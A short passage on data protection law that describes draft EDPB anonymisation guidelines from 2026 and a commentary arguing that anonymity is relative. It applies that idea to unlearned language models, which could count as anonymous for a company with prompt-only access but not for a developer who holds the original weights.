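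The EDPB has since drafted more general rules, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and took comments on them until 30 October 2026. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that, under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use. If authorities apply this to language models, an unlearned model could be anonymous for a company that can only send it prompts, but not for the developer who still has the original weights.
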